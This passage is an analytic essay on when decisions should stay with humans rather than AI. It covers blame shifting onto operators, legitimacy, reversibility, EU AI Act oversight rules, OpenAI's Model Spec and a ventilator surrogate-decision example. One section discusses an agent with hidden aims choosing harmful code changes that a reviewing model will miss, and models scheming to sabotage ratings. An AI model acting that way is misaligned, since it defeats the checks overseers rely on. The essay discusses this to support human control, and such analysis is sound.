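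One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft, and kept pulling when he needed to push it down. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up. It had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover causes an accident, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

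In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian. The car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

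Elish notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, so misplaced blame is a reason to change who gets blamed, not to remove the autopilot. She also writes that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover, so the operator in a moral crumple zone may still have made a real mistake. Blame doesn't always fall on the operator, either. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Elish chose well-known accidents, so her article shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

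An organisation can reduce the risk by checking that the person who approves an agent's changes has enough information to notice a bad one, enough time to read it and the authority to refuse it. If the online shop expects an engineer to approve 60 changes an hour, the manager who set that pace should answer for most of the errors that get through.

### Decisions that people accept

Legitimacy depends on whether the people subject to a decision have good reason to accept the decider's authority. A defendant may accept a harsh sentence from a judge who listened to him and whom a higher court can overrule, but reject the same sentence from a program. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) discusses the case of Eric Loomis, who challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from a commercial program. Wisconsin's supreme court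 upheld the sentence in 2016, ruling that judges may consider such scores but may not let them determine the sentence.

However, people's acceptance of a decision doesn't make it fair. They have accepted biased judges, and they may reject a fairer procedure because it is unfamiliar. Acceptance also doesn't always require a human decider. If an elected council votes to let a model set parking fines and can reverse that vote, the fines have a democratic basis even though no official sets each one. An unelected clerk who sets fines by personal habit has a weaker claim to people's acceptance.

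Legitimacy requires that people, or their representatives, can choose who or what makes decisions and can later change that choice. Whether a person must also decide each case depends on what is at stake. Most people would probably want a person to hear their case before they were sentenced to prison, but they may not care who or what calculates a parking fine.

### A check that isn't another model

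Comparing expected losses assumes that errors are accidental, but the errors of a model with hidden aims would not be random. Suppose a reviewing model catches 95% of the faults in an agent's code. If the agent runs on the same model and is trying to get a harmful change through, it may be able to choose one that the reviewer will miss. The 95% catch rate would then be a poor measure of the danger.

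Jain and colleagues argue that one reason to keep people involved in rating AI output is that future models might "scheme" and sabotage the ratings. They acknowledge that people can do this too, but point out that institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. They also suggest that a mixed team may be harder to exploit, because a trick that works on the model may not work on the person. A flaw that models share can also distort the ratings, even if no model has a hidden aim, and models' errors overlap more with each other's than with people's.

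People are unreliable reviewers in other ways, though. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that a second model blocked. A capable model might also persuade or mislead the person who checks it. Replacing the reviewing model with a tired engineer would therefore make the shop less safe against ordinary errors, and possibly against deliberate ones.

The security argument supports human control over the system more strongly than human control over each action. An engineer can decide which files the agent may open, choose at random which changes to investigate, and keep an off switch that the agent can't reach. These powers don't require the engineer to judge code more accurately than the agent. The reviewing model can keep checking every command, as long as it isn't the only safeguard.

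### Taking a decision back

A handover can be hard to reverse because the people who used to decide have left or lost their skills. Suppose the insurer would save $200,000 a year by having its model decide every claim and dismissing its handlers. Each year there is a one in ten chance that a new kind of forgery gets past the model and costs the insurer an extra $1 million a year until handlers take the work back.

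If the insurer needs two years to hire and train new handlers, the forgery costs $2 million. Given the one in ten chance, the expected loss is $200,000, which cancels the annual saving. If the insurer keeps enough trained staff to take over within a month, the expected loss falls to about $8,300. Keeping those staff for $100,000 a year would still leave it more than $90,000 a year better off than dismissing everyone. Here the need for reversibility justifies keeping some trained staff but does not justify refusing the handover.

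Comparing the reliability of humans and AI is not enough to decide who should hold authority if nobody can take that authority back. Critics use the word "handoverism" for plans to let AI systems take charge of society. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) regards this as a bad outcome but finds the proposed alternatives either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligent AI at all.

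The most direct objection to keeping decisions reversible is that a sufficiently wise and kind AI would use authority better than people would, so keeping the power to take it back would only cause harm. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), which argues against handing over control, attributes a view of this kind to the blogger Scott Alexander: people should simply tell a superintelligence with godlike intelligence and benevolence, "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." This assumes that the AI is benevolent, which people would have to establish before giving up control. If they were wrong, they could not correct the mistake. Delay also does permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients whom a better decision-maker would have saved. That harm is a strong reason to hand over decisions that people can reverse, but a weak reason to give up the power to reverse them.

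### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that help judges apply the law. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too much on the system, interpret its outputs, and intervene or override it when necessary. The article generally doesn't require a person to make each decision, but when a system identifies people remotely, for example by face, in most cases two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

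These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament (2026) voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them until the necessary standards and support were ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending regulation came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include courts. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope reports that the date for high-risk AI built into products is 2 August 2028.

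Governments have also made broader commitments. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office reported in November 2026 that Andy Burnham had called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to seek an agreement covering human oversight during its G20 presidency in 2027. After Presidents Trump and Xi met, also in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this commitment. "Involved" could mean choosing a target or pressing a button to confirm one, so the wording does little to establish how much of the decision a human must make.

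Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some banned decisions made by an algorithm alone, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. Green found that all of them assume abilities that people mostly lack. People often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong. Such policies can make matters worse by making a faulty algorithm look safe and by creating a moral crumple zone, in which blame for the algorithm's errors shifts from the agency that bought it to the frontline staff who use it.

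Before the agency adopts an algorithm, Green would instead require it to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all and to provide evidence that people can perform the planned oversight. The public would then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that oversight rules barely address whether people can realistically do what is required of them, but they think better design and training could help. The experiments on AI advice partly support both sides, since clinicians' vetoes raised accuracy in some tasks and lowered it in others. These mixed results support Green's demand for evidence more than a general conclusion that oversight fails. Green's first criticism also doesn't affect every purpose of human involvement. An official who rarely catches an algorithm's errors may still be able to hear an appeal and consider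 facts the algorithm never received. Green's remedy is also weaker in practice if the supplier replaces the model every few months, because the agency's evidence may be out of date by the time the public has reviewed it.

### Human agency in OpenAI's Model Spec

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

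The Spec applies this to a case where the model may predict a person's wishes better than the person can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's example of a user who wants to send an angry email and might later regret it. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over. But it should not act as though a predicted change of heart had already happened, a rule that applies the sound part of the preference argument.

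Mowshowitz also describes a new section on oversight that requires the model to support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, make its actions easy to follow, and report any sign that oversight has failed. The model may disagree with a decision, but should do so openly. It also should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. The Spec also leaves legitimacy unresolved. Users direct the model within limits set by developers, who work within limits set by OpenAI, and the public doesn't vote on these limits. Because the Spec describes intended behaviour, an organisation still has to test what the models do.

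### Deciding for a patient who can't speak

Suppose a patient is unconscious and depends on a ventilator. The doctors agree that he will not recover much, and he left no instructions. The remaining question is whether he would want the treatment to stop. His daughter knows him well, but she could be wrong because she is predicting his wishes, not stating her own.

A hospital could test such predictions in advance by describing the situation to 1,000 healthy people and asking what they would want. A model and a relative of each person would then try to predict that person's answer. The results below are invented.

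| Prediction | Relatives | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 780 |
| Would stop treatment that the person wants | 100 | 110 |
| Would continue treatment that the person doesn't want | 200 | 110 |

The model is eight percentage points more accurate than the relatives, but the hospital leaves the decision with them. Accountability is only a modest reason for this, since the hospital could take responsibility for the model's errors. Legitimacy is a stronger reason, because a family that took part in the decision has more reason to accept it than one that was only told the result. Security matters too, since a flaw in the model could affect every patient in the same way, while a relative's mistake affects only one.

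The patient might also have wanted his daughter to decide, even knowing that she could be wrong. He was the authority on who should decide for him, so following her decision would respect that wish even if she misjudged what he wanted done. But some patients would prefer the more accurate model, and the hospital can't know a patient's preference without asking.

Leaving the decision with relatives would cause 80 more errors per 1,000 patients than giving it to the AI. Relatives would continue unwanted treatment for 90 more people and stop wanted treatment for ten fewer. They would do less harm overall only if losing wanted treatment is more than nine times as bad as receiving unwanted treatment. Patients bear most of the harm, spending weeks on a ventilator that they would have refused, and they can't object. A daughter may live with doubt about her choice, and the hospital pays for the longer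 treatment if nobody else does.

The hospital can reduce the number of extra errors relatives make by asking people to record their wishes before they fall ill. If 400 of the 1,000 had done so and doctors followed those wishes, relatives would decide for only 600. At the same error rates, relatives would make 180 errors instead of 300, and the gap between their errors and the model's would fall from 80 to 48. The hospital could also show relatives the model's prediction, but it would need to test whether they then decided better.
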